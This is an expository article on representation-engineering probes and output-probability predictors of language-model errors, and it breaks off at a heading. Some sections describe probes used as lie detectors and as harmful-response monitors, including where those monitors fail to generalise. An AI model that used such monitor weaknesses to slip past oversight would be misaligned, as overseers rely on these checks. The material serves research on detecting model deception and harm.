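# Representation-engineering probes as predictors of model behaviour, compared with logits and log-probabilities

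## Hidden states, logits and probes

Representation engineering (RepE) is a set of methods for studying and steering neural networks through their internal representations, the vectors a network computes between input and output. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach and divides it into reading and control. Representation reading looks for a pattern in the vectors that corresponds to a concept such as truthfulness, or to a process such as lying. Representation control changes the vectors to change what the model writes. The basic reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), reduces a concept to one direction in the vector space and scores new text along it. This works only if models encode concepts in roughly that form, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze,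 Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports much stronger support for the weak version of the hypothesis (some features are linear) than for the strong version (all features are linear).

Reading can also be used to predict behaviour. If a direction tracks whether an answer is true, a score along that direction should help identify the questions a model gets wrong. A language model also produces a probability for every word it might write next, and those probabilities carry information about its errors too, so it isn't obvious which source is better. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, trained linear classifiers on a model's "yes" probabilities for some 50 follow-up questions. These classifiers often matched or beat linear classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors.

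### From a question to a probability

Before a model can process a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. It usually gives common words such as "is" their own token and splits rarer words into pieces. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as examples of these pieces. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a starting vector.

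The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to the vector at each position. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block transforms the vector at that position.

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell$$

The vector $h_\ell$, at one layer and one token position, is a hidden state, or activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the running sum the residual stream. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 80 layers and 8,192 numbers for the 70-billion one. If the question about Australia takes seven tokens, the smaller model computes 224 hidden states for it, one per layer and position. Each position in these models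 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so only the hidden states at the last position can draw on the whole question. This is one reason researchers often take their vector from there.

After the last layer $L$, two more operations turn the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with the logits written separately as $z$:

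$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

LN is the final normalisation. Llama 2 and many other current models use a variant that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The division removes the vector's length, which therefore has practically no effect on the output. Some accounts omit the normalisation. For example, Ferrando and colleagues' formula for splitting the logits into contributions from each component applies $W_U$ directly to $h_L$. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode for GPT-2 includes the normalisation.

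The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is an unbounded score, computed as the dot product of its row with the normalised hidden state. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), so the 8-billion-parameter model maps a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to 128,256 logits.

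Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

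Most answers contain more than one token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Researchers usually add log-probabilities instead, because products of many small numbers are awkward to handle. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.54 and a log-probability of −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62. Each further token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so short answers tend to have higher raw log-probabilities.

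### Levels of access

The way a developer releases a model determines how much of this chain an outsider can see. White-box access includes everything, even the hidden states, as with a model whose weights anyone can download. Grey-box access includes output probabilities, often for only the few most likely tokens at each step, while black-box access includes only the text.

Papers don't all use these terms the same way. Sam and colleagues call their own method black-box although it uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and they class the distribution over the whole vocabulary as white-box because commercial interfaces rarely expose all of it. They also show that when an interface gives no probabilities, one can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it replies "yes", which blurs the line between grey-box and black-box access. No similar method recovers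 a hidden state from a handful of replies. Most customers of a closed model therefore can't use a hidden-state method, though its developer can, and the method has to predict better to justify that restriction.

### Linear probes

A probe is a classifier that takes a vector from a model and predicts some property. In the general form given in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), an original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, $f_l(x)$ is its representation at layer $l$, and a second model $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$ (here a label, not a logit). The original model stays frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), an early paper on probing image classifiers, compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network that measure it without influencing it.

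For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe on a hidden state $h$ is

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The dot product measures how far $h$ lies along the direction $w$, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression is the usual way to find $w$ and $b$. It takes a set of examples with known labels and picks the values that give those labels the highest probability. The problem is convex, meaning that the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

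A probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still be useless. A probe on the smaller Llama model has 4,097 adjustable parameters. Given 500 labelled questions, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. Such a probe has overfitted, meaning that it has memorised accidental features of its examples. The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, commonly $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, to the quantity that logistic regression minimises. Increasing a weight is then worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. With $\lambda$ near zero, the probe can still overfit, and with a very large $\lambda$, its output barely depends on the hidden state.

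Researchers judge a probe on a test set, examples not used for fitting, because a perfect score on the training examples means so little. They need a third set, the validation set, to choose $\lambda$ and the layer. Someone who fits 32 probes, one per layer, and reports whichever does best on the test set has used the test set for fitting, so the reported score will be somewhat too high. The log-probability of an answer has no weights to fit, while a linear classifier on all of Llama 3's logits has more than 128,000, about thirty times as many as a probe on the smaller model's hidden state. Fitting may therefore explain part of any difference in score between two such predictors.

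### Labels and scores

In this literature, "predicting behaviour" means predicting a label for each input that records whether the model's answer to a question is correct or whether its response to a request is harmful. Sam and colleagues contrast this instance-level prediction with forecasts of a model's average score on a whole task. To label answers to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, they checked for an exact match with the reference answer. For mathematics and programming problems, they used another model, GPT-4o, to judge correctness. Any mistake by the judge becomes an error in the labels, which limits how reliably any predictor can be scored.

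Strictly, the label applies to an answer rather than a question, because a model that samples its tokens may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Sam and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the most likely token at each step.

A prediction can be made before the model answers, from the hidden state or the probabilities at the end of the question, or afterwards, when the text includes the answer. Sam and colleagues record the model's stated confidence at both points. The later prediction can use more information, so a comparison that gives the answer to only one method is weak evidence about whether hidden states predict behaviour better than outputs do.

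The usual score for such predictions is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe has scored five answers, with "correct" as the positive class:

| Answer | Probe's score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no |
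| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | no |

Pairing each of the three correct answers (A, B and D) with each of the two wrong ones (C and E) gives six pairs. A and B both score above C and E, while D scores above E but below C. The probe therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. For example, Sam and colleagues report 0.45 for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the model's confidence after it had seen its own answer.

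Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, depends on the chosen cut-off. The probe in the table classifies three of the five answers correctly with a cut-off of 0.5 and four with a cut-off of 0.3. AUROC needs no cut-off, and a predictor can't raise it by always guessing the more common class. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a predictor that always outputs "correct" has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an answer's probability and its log-probability give the same AUROC, and a predictor can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are far too high. AUROC is also noisy when one class is small. The table has only two wrong answers, so swapping a right answer and a wrong answer that are next to each other in the ranking changes the AUROC by a sixth.

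### Present, findable, used

A high probe score invites three different conclusions, and it supports them unequally.

The weakest claim is that the vector contains information about the property, which can be nearly useless in practice. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in a picture. On validation images, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. The later layers add no information about the picture, because everything they compute comes from the pixels. They transform that information into a form a linear classifier can use.

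Whether a probe can find the information depends on the probe as much as on the vector, and researchers disagree about which probe to use. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. But a complex probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by giving probes randomised labels, which a probe can only memorise. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while non-linear probes did well on both. This favours linear probes, but when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another form.

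A probe score cannot establish the strongest conclusion, that the model uses the information. Evidence of use has to come from intervention. Elazar and colleagues (2021, described by Belinkov) removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's hidden states by repeatedly fitting linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. Properties that probes had decoded with high accuracy did not always matter much for the model's predictions. In an earlier experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) nudged hidden states in the direction favoured by a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the model got better on sentences that test agreement. Together, these results suggest that models use some, but not all, of the information that probes can decode. Zou and colleagues likewise say that their own reading method provides evidence of correlation only. For stronger conclusions,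 they ask for experiments that stimulate or suppress the pattern the method identifies, remove it, or remove it and then restore it.

A probe can predict a model's behaviour from information the model itself doesn't use. For example, it might flag likely errors by detecting that a question concerns an obscure topic, which works as long as obscure topics and errors go together. Such a probe can fail on new data where that correlation doesn't hold. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, that scored 99.6% at recognising malicious requests from the dataset it was trained on. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests, it scored 29.5% and 34.2%. A probe on the larger Gemma-3-27b-it fell from 100% to 16.5% and 21.7%. These probes classified the request rather than the model's response, so they are not predictors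 of behaviour in the sense above, but probes that do predict behaviour can overfit to their training data in the same way. The figures show that the direction that best separated the training dataset was largely specific to that dataset, but they don't show that the hidden states lack information about harmfulness.

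## How a representation-engineering probe is built

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) is the original method for building a representation-engineering probe. A researcher shows a model a set of texts that differ in some concept, records the hidden states, and finds the direction in which those states differ most, called the reading vector. Zou and colleagues compare the procedure to a brain scan. Some later papers use the name RepE (representation engineering) for a simpler method, an ordinary classifier trained on one hidden state, so results about one method may not apply to the other.

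### Templates for concepts and functions

LAT begins with a prompt template. For a concept such as truthfulness, the general form is:

> Consider the amount of *concept* in the following: *stimulus* The amount of *concept* is

The stimulus is the text to assess. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it is a question and a proposed answer. The prompt ends where the model would have to give its verdict, so the hidden state at that point is likely to reflect the model's assessment. When Zou and colleagues removed the prompt template in a test on pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, accuracy dropped sharply.

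A function is a process that the model carries out, such as lying. To find a direction for a function, the researchers change the instruction and keep the text the same. For honesty, they took true statements from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell and used each one as the model's reply in two prompts. In one prompt they told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other to pretend to be a dishonest one. Because the reply is identical, any difference between its hidden states in the two prompts comes from the instruction. The researchers record a hidden state at every token of the reply, because the model has to be honest or dishonest throughout. A concept reading needs only one hidden state per prompt.

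Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a similar design for deception. They cut the last five words from each true statement, so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. They also fit their probes only on the tokens of the reply, which are 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. The system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe fitted on its tokens could succeed just by detecting that word.

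The choice of template affects what the score can predict. A concept reading measures how the model assesses a text it is given, while a function reading is meant to measure what the model itself is doing. Zou and colleagues found that concept templates for morality and power gave useful readings of the model's judgements about scenarios, but that the function template was better for tracking the model's own tendency to act immorally or seek power.

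A function reading still has to generalise from instructed behaviour to spontaneous behaviour. On new statements, the honesty vector identified which instruction the model had received with over 90% accuracy, but a model that lies without being told to may not produce the same pattern. Reversing the sign of the vector's score turned it into a lie detector. In scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie, the detector's score rose when the model lied. It also rose on the phrase "say that I did better", in a reply where the model told the truth and then mentioned the temptation to lie. The direction therefore seems to respond to the topic of lying as well as to the act.

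### Choosing the token and the layer

Written as a formula, the data for a concept $c$ are the hidden states

$$A_c = \{\,\mathrm{Rep}(M, T_c(s_i))[-1] : s_i \in S\,\}$$

where $S$ is the set of stimuli, $T_c(s_i)$ is the template filled in with stimulus $s_i$, and $\mathrm{Rep}$ returns the hidden states of model $M$ at a chosen layer. The index $-1$ selects the last token, which in the template above is the word "is". For a function $f$ there are two sets, one for each instruction:

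$$A_f^{\pm} = \{\,h^{\pm}(q, a_{1:k}) : (q,a)\in S,\ k = 1, \dots, |a|\,\}$$

Here $q$ is the request, $a_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the reply, and $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the hidden states at token $k$ of the reply under the two instructions, so a larger $k$ gives hidden states from later in the reply.

Concept probes use the last token by default, but they can use the concept word in the template instead. For the pleasantness of a scenario, the template contains the word "happiness", and Zou and colleagues got high accuracy from that token in the middle layers and from the last token in the middle and later layers. A misleading prompt can reduce accuracy less at the concept word than at the last token. When the user suggested an answer in the prompt, accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fell from 76.5% to 74.6% at "happiness" and from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last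 token. But on ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model fell more at the last piece of the word "truthfulness" (from 71.9% to 51.3%) than at the last token (from 77.2% to 59.8%).

Every layer has its own hidden states and therefore its own reading vector. The best layer varies with the model and the concept. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, truthfulness was easy to read in almost all the middle and late layers, but in the base model, the version before chat training, accuracy often declined in the later layers. For their lie detector, Zou and colleagues added up the scores from the middle 20 layers instead of picking a single layer.

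### From pairs to a reading vector

The next step is to arrange the stimuli in pairs and subtract one hidden state from the other. Subtraction removes whatever the two have in common, including most of the effect of the template. The differences are

$$d_i = h(s_i) - h(s_{i+1}) \quad\text{for concepts,} \qquad d_i = (-1)^i\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}) \quad\text{for functions,}$$

where $i$ runs over the pairs of stimuli in the first formula, and $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are matching hidden states under the two instructions in the second. The procedure then normalises the differences and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation:

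$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \sum_i \big((d_i - \bar d)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The first principal component, $v$, is the reading vector. To score a new text, the researcher normalises its hidden state $h$ in the same way as those of the training stimuli, then takes the dot product $h \cdot v$.

The factor $(-1)^i$ flips the sign of every other difference, which is necessary because PCA subtracts the average $\bar d$ before measuring variation. If every difference were "honest minus dishonest", the contrast between honesty and dishonesty would be in that average, and PCA would remove it. With alternating signs, the average is close to zero and the contrast shows up as variation. Randomly ordered concept pairs don't need this step, because the more truthful text already comes first in some pairs and second in others.

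Zou and colleagues say that LAT usually works with 5 to 128 stimuli, although their appendix gives the same range as a number of pairs. Either way, the examples are far fewer than the thousands of entries in a hidden state, which makes the method somewhat unstable. Accuracy may be much lower than average in a small fraction of runs, which they attribute to samples where the first component captures some superficial feature of the texts. Pairs that differ strongly in the concept give more consistent results, but random pairs are often good enough.

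### Where the labels enter

Zou and colleagues call LAT unsupervised because PCA uses no labels. They do use labels to choose the sign of the vector and the layer, neither of which PCA can determine.

PCA leaves the sign of $v$ arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ capture the same variation. With the wrong sign, false answers get the high scores, and an AUROC of 0.83 becomes 0.17. A few labelled examples are enough to choose the sign, and they can also be used to find the layer that best separates true from false. For TruthfulQA, the researchers used 50 questions from ARC as stimuli and 25 more, with labels, to choose the sign and layer. In another version, they used five examples written by the model itself as stimuli and five more to choose the sign and layer. In a third version, they used the same six examples for both purposes.

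This is much less supervision than an ordinary probe gets. In a model with 32 layers, the method uses the labels to choose among 64 candidates (32 layers times two signs), whereas logistic regression uses them to set thousands of weights. The choice of layer can still matter a lot. In the third version of the TruthfulQA experiment, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% with the layer chosen on the six examples and 64.2% with the layer that did best on the test questions.

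Some knowledge of the right answers also goes into the stimuli, so "unsupervised" describes only the step that computes the direction. The researcher who writes an honest and a dishonest instruction knows which hidden states belong to which. Each of the six examples in the TruthfulQA experiment came with a deliberately false answer. For the concept of power, Zou and colleagues paired scenarios from a labelled ranking, and the resulting vectors generalised better when the paired scenarios were further apart in the ranking.

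### An example in two dimensions

A small example shows when PCA finds the concept and when it doesn't. Suppose hidden states have only two entries. The first is higher for true answers than for false ones, and the second increases with the length of the answer. A researcher collects four pairs, each with one true and one false answer. Subtracting false from true gives

$$(1,a),\quad (1,a),\quad (1,-a),\quad (1,-a)$$

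The true answer is the longer one in two pairs and the shorter one in the other two, and $a$ says how strongly length affects the hidden state. With alternating signs the differences become

$$(1,a),\quad (-1,-a),\quad (1,-a),\quad (-1,a)$$

They average to zero, so PCA has nothing to subtract. Their covariance matrix is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

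The variation along the truth axis is 1 and along the length axis $a^2$, and the first component is whichever axis has more. (All four differences have the same length as vectors, so scaling each to length 1 would not change the outcome.)

| | Variation along truth | Variation along length | First component | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.25 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $a = 3$ | 1 | 9 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

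At $a = 0.5$, LAT finds the truth axis. At $a = 3$, it finds the length axis, and the reading vector doesn't separate true answers from false ones. If each pair lies symmetrically around the origin, the true answers in the first two pairs score 1.5 and the false ones −1.5, and the scores are reversed in the other two pairs. The AUROC is 0.5 whichever sign the vector has, so using labels to choose the sign can't help. Using them to choose a different layer might, if length matters less there.

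Difference-in-means subtracts the average hidden state of the false answers from that of the true ones. For paired data, this equals the average of the original differences, before any sign changes. The two $+a$ entries cancel the two $-a$ entries, so the result is (1, 0) for any value of $a$. But this method requires the researcher to know which answers are true.

Difference-in-means depends on this cancellation, which small samples often lack. If the true answer were longer in three of the four pairs, the average difference at $a = 3$ would be (1, 1.5), and this direction would put the remaining pair in the wrong order. Random pairing also makes PCA fail at a smaller $a$ than in the example. About half of all random pairs from a balanced set contain two true or two false answers, so they don't differ along the truth axis. This reduces the variation along that axis to about 0.5, and PCA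 picks the length direction once $a$ exceeds about 0.71 rather than 1.

A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions and many irrelevant features that could dominate the first principal component. The template makes this less likely by prompting the model to assess the concept, which should increase variation along the concept's direction. Which fitting method works best in practice is a separate, experimental question.

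### Two methods with one name

Sam and colleagues include a baseline called "RepE" in their follow-up-question experiments, citing Zou and colleagues. They describe training a logistic regression on the model's hidden state at the last token position to predict whether the model's answer is correct. They use up to 5,000 labelled examples per dataset, or 1,000 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They keep the default regularisation of the scikit-learn software library and weight the two classes equally because a model may get most of a hard dataset wrong. The baseline omits LAT's template, pairing and layer search.

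| | LAT reading vector | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Template that asks about the concept | No concept template |
| Vector used for fitting | Difference between paired hidden states | Single hidden state |
| Layer | Chosen with a few labelled examples | No search |
| Source of the direction | First principal component | Logistic regression |
| Typical training data | 5 to 128 stimuli, mostly unlabelled | Thousands of labelled examples |

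The broader use of the name has some basis in the original paper. Zou and colleagues list supervised linear probes among the models that could be used for LAT's last step, and the survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues describes a supervised probe or PCA as the usual choice. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) uses "representation engineering" even more broadly, for any method that reads or modifies hidden states. Its probes for harmful responses are classifiers trained on 20,000 labelled examples.

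A result about last-token probes may not hold for LAT reading vectors, partly because the two methods use different information. LAT shows the model a proposed answer and prompts it to judge that answer. Without such a prompt, the hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, and an assessment of the answer may be absent or hard to find there. A reading vector might therefore do better than the model's log-probabilities even if a last-token probe does worse. But LAT's template can also give it an unfair advantage, because it is in effect a follow-up question. A baseline made from the model's output should include the same question before the advantage is attributed to the hidden states.

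The fitting also differs. In the two-dimensional example, logistic regression would find the truth axis even at $a = 3$, because length doesn't predict the labels, so a last-token probe can succeed where the reading vector fails. But regression will also use any accidental feature that correlates with the labels in its training data, which can make the probe fail on new datasets. PCA finds its direction without using the labels, so it can pick up an accidental feature only if that feature varies a lot.

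### Pooling over tokens

A response may have hundreds of tokens, each with its own hidden state, and a probe has to turn them into one score. Bajwa and Poesio therefore define a probe as a combination of an estimator, which finds the direction, and a pooling rule, which combines the tokens. The rules that Guan and colleagues compare come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which also covers two others, the maximum over single tokens and an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens. For a response with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the four rules in the comparison are:

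| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t + b$ |
| Last token | $w \cdot h_T + b$ |
| Rolling | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=i}^{i+W-1}(w \cdot h_t + b)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot h_t) + b$, with $\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot h_1, \dots, q \cdot h_T)$ |

Because the probe is linear, scoring the average hidden state gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The rolling rule averages the scores in each short window of tokens (16 in Guan and colleagues' experiments) and keeps the highest average. The attention rule learns a second vector, $q$, that determines each token's weight.

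Suppose the six tokens of a response score 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The mean is 1, the last-token score is 0, and a rolling score with a window of two is 3. If the response were 60 tokens long and the other 58 scored 0, the mean would drop to 0.1, but the rolling score would still be 3. Mean pooling therefore suits properties that run through a whole text, while the rolling score is better for detecting a short harmful passage in a long reply.

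The last token matters in LAT because the template ends just before the verdict. In an ordinary response, the last token may be a full stop or a formatting marker, and its hidden state may not summarise the response. Formatting tokens can also make an average of hidden states less informative. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on high-stakes requests, formatting tokens made up 53% of each training text and were identical in both classes, so the researchers removed them before pooling.

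No pooling rule is best in every setting. Guan and colleagues trained probes on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to detect harmful responses. On the model's own responses, mean pooling had the highest AUROC (0.982), followed by the last token (0.972), rolling (0.971) and attention (0.965). They then ran responses from a much smaller Qwen model through the large one to get hidden states. On these responses, rolling had the highest AUROC (0.962) and mean pooling the lowest (0.844), with the last token at 0.917.

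The differences were larger when the probes had to flag harmful responses while the model was still writing. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses and falsely flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while the last-token probe caught 61.8% and falsely flagged 14.5%. Part of this gap may come from training, because the mean and last-token probes were trained for 200 epochs and the other two for only one, at a lower learning rate.

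EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested pooling rules on two small Gemma models from Google. Mean pooling generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. An attention probe with a learned preference for position can in principle reproduce a last-token probe exactly by putting all its weight on the final position. But attention probes were not clearly better on the collection where the last token did well, so the added flexibility did not reliably improve results after training. A comparison with output probabilities that uses only a last-token probe may therefore understate how well hidden states can predict.

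### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment that can support a claim about a reading vector:

- Correlation: the score along the vector predicts the concept or behaviour.
- Manipulation: adding or subtracting the vector changes what the model does, which is evidence of a causal effect.
- Termination: removing the pattern makes the model worse at the task, which suggests that the model needs it.
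- Recovery: after the researcher removes the concept completely, restoring only the identified pattern brings the performance back, which suggests that the pattern is sufficient.

They illustrate the first three with the direction for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For correlation, they measured how accurately the direction classified new scenarios. For manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, once with the vector added to its hidden states and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then checked whether the first continuation was more positive. For termination, they removed the component of the hidden state along the vector,

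$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

and measured the drop in accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, removing the truth axis (1, 0) turns a true answer at (0.5, 1.5) into (0, 1.5) and a false one at (−0.5, −1.5) into (0, −1.5). The two still differ in length, but nothing about their truth is left.

A direction can pass one test and fail another. Logistic regression gave the most accurate direction for classifying scenarios, but adding or subtracting it barely changed what the model wrote. Another direction, the difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate", did well on both correlation and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio also found that steering could work best at a much earlier layer than detection.

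Even high accuracy and AUROC are evidence only of correlation. Correlation is enough to predict behaviour as long as it holds wherever someone applies the probe. Zou and colleagues argue that reading methods that also allow control deserve more trust because the evidence for them is causal. Causal evidence is a reason to expect a direction to keep working in new situations, but it doesn't make the direction a better predictor in familiar ones, as the logistic regression result shows.

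## Predictors built from the model's output

Researchers can also predict a model's errors from its output. Their predictors range from a classifier with one weight for every token in the vocabulary to the probability of a single word. Some require no generation beyond the original answer, while others require more samples or more questions. Comparisons of hidden states with "the output" may therefore test quite different things in different papers.

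### Classifiers on next-token scores

A full-logit probe is a linear probe on $u$, the vector of the model's scores for every vocabulary token at one position, rather than on a hidden state. For Llama 3, the probe has 128,256 weights, and fitting them requires labelled examples and access to the whole distribution.

The entries of $u$ can be logits or probabilities. Sam and colleagues call their baseline "Full Logits" but describe its input as the model's distribution over the vocabulary, which suggests probabilities. The choice matters for a linear classifier. If a token's probability varies by only 0.001 between questions, the token needs a weight of 1,000 to change the probe's score by 1, and regularisation penalises such a large weight heavily. A regularised probe on probabilities therefore depends mostly on the few tokens the model might plausibly write next. An unlikely token's logit,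 however, can vary as much as a likely one's.

Some interfaces return only the $k$ most likely tokens. For the GPT models, Sam and colleagues fill in the top five values and set the rest of the vector to zero. A zero then means only that the token ranked below fifth, and the probe learns nothing about tokens that never reach the top five in its training examples.

Both kinds of classifier use the scores at a single position. If the model is about to write a full sentence, the scores at the end of the question mostly reflect how that sentence will begin.

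### The probability of a generated answer

The usual log-probability baseline looks only at the tokens the model wrote. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the summed log-probability is

$$s(y) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

This score is a single number that needs no labelled data, and the model computes everything in it while answering. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) uses the equivalent score $1 - P(y \mid x)$ as its simplest measure of uncertainty.

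The sum tends to fall with every extra token, so researchers often divide it by $L$. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes the software behind that benchmark, calls it the length-normalised sequence probability. Its reciprocal is the perplexity. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. The assumption may fail on a dataset such as TriviaQA, where the reference answers are typically short.

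To see what the division does, suppose that a model can answer "What is the capital of Australia?" in six ways, that each word is one token, and that the token ending the answer can be ignored.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| It's Canberra | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Sydney | 0.1 | 0.10 |
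| The capital is Sydney | 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.04 |
| It's Sydney | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |

A model that takes the most likely token at each step writes "The capital is Canberra". The summed log-probability is log 0.36, or −1.02, which suggests considerable doubt, although 84% of the probability is on answers that name Canberra. The length-normalised probability is 0.77, but much of the increase comes from the words "capital" and "is". These words also raise the score of the wrong answer "The capital is Sydney", which has a length-normalised probability of 0.45, well above the 0.30 for "Canberra" alone.

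### Token entropy

The probability of an answer ignores how the model divided the remaining probability among other tokens. Vashurin and colleagues note that this discards a lot of information. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position:

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<l}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<l})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so an interface that returns probabilities for only a few tokens allows only an approximation. Taking the average or maximum over the answer's tokens gives a single score. This also requires no labels.

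In the example, the entropy is 1.28 at the first token, zero at the next two and 0.33 at the last, with a mean of 0.40. The first value mostly reflects a choice between phrasings, and the last reflects uncertainty about the city. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

### Answer options and competing phrasings

When a question comes with fixed options $c_1, \dots, c_m$, a researcher can compare their probabilities directly:

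$$r_i = \frac{P(c_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} P(c_j \mid x)}$$

The largest $r_i$ serves as a confidence score without any training. All $m$ values can instead be inputs to a classifier trained on labelled examples. Dividing by the total hides the options' combined probability. If the options in the example are "Canberra" and "Sydney", their probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25, and so would 0.003 and 0.001.

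The other 0.60 went to different wordings of the same two answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that this can make a model appear to choose wrongly. If "computer" is the correct option and "PC" isn't listed, any probability the model gives to "PC" doesn't count towards the correct answer. Their correction reweights each option by how likely it is given the task in general but not the particular question.

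*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the lost probability as

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{i} \big(P(G_i \mid x) - P(c_i \mid x)\big)$$

where $G_i$ contains option $c_i$ and all its synonyms. The paper also gives a condition under which the problem is harmless. If the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, no reassignment of it can change which option wins. The example fails this test, since 0.60 is larger than the gap of 0.20, although "Canberra" would win anyway. Even when the winner is safe, the confidence score can still be off. Sam and colleagues mostly avoid the issue by using letters or "True" and "False" as the options, which have few synonyms.

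### Sampling several answers

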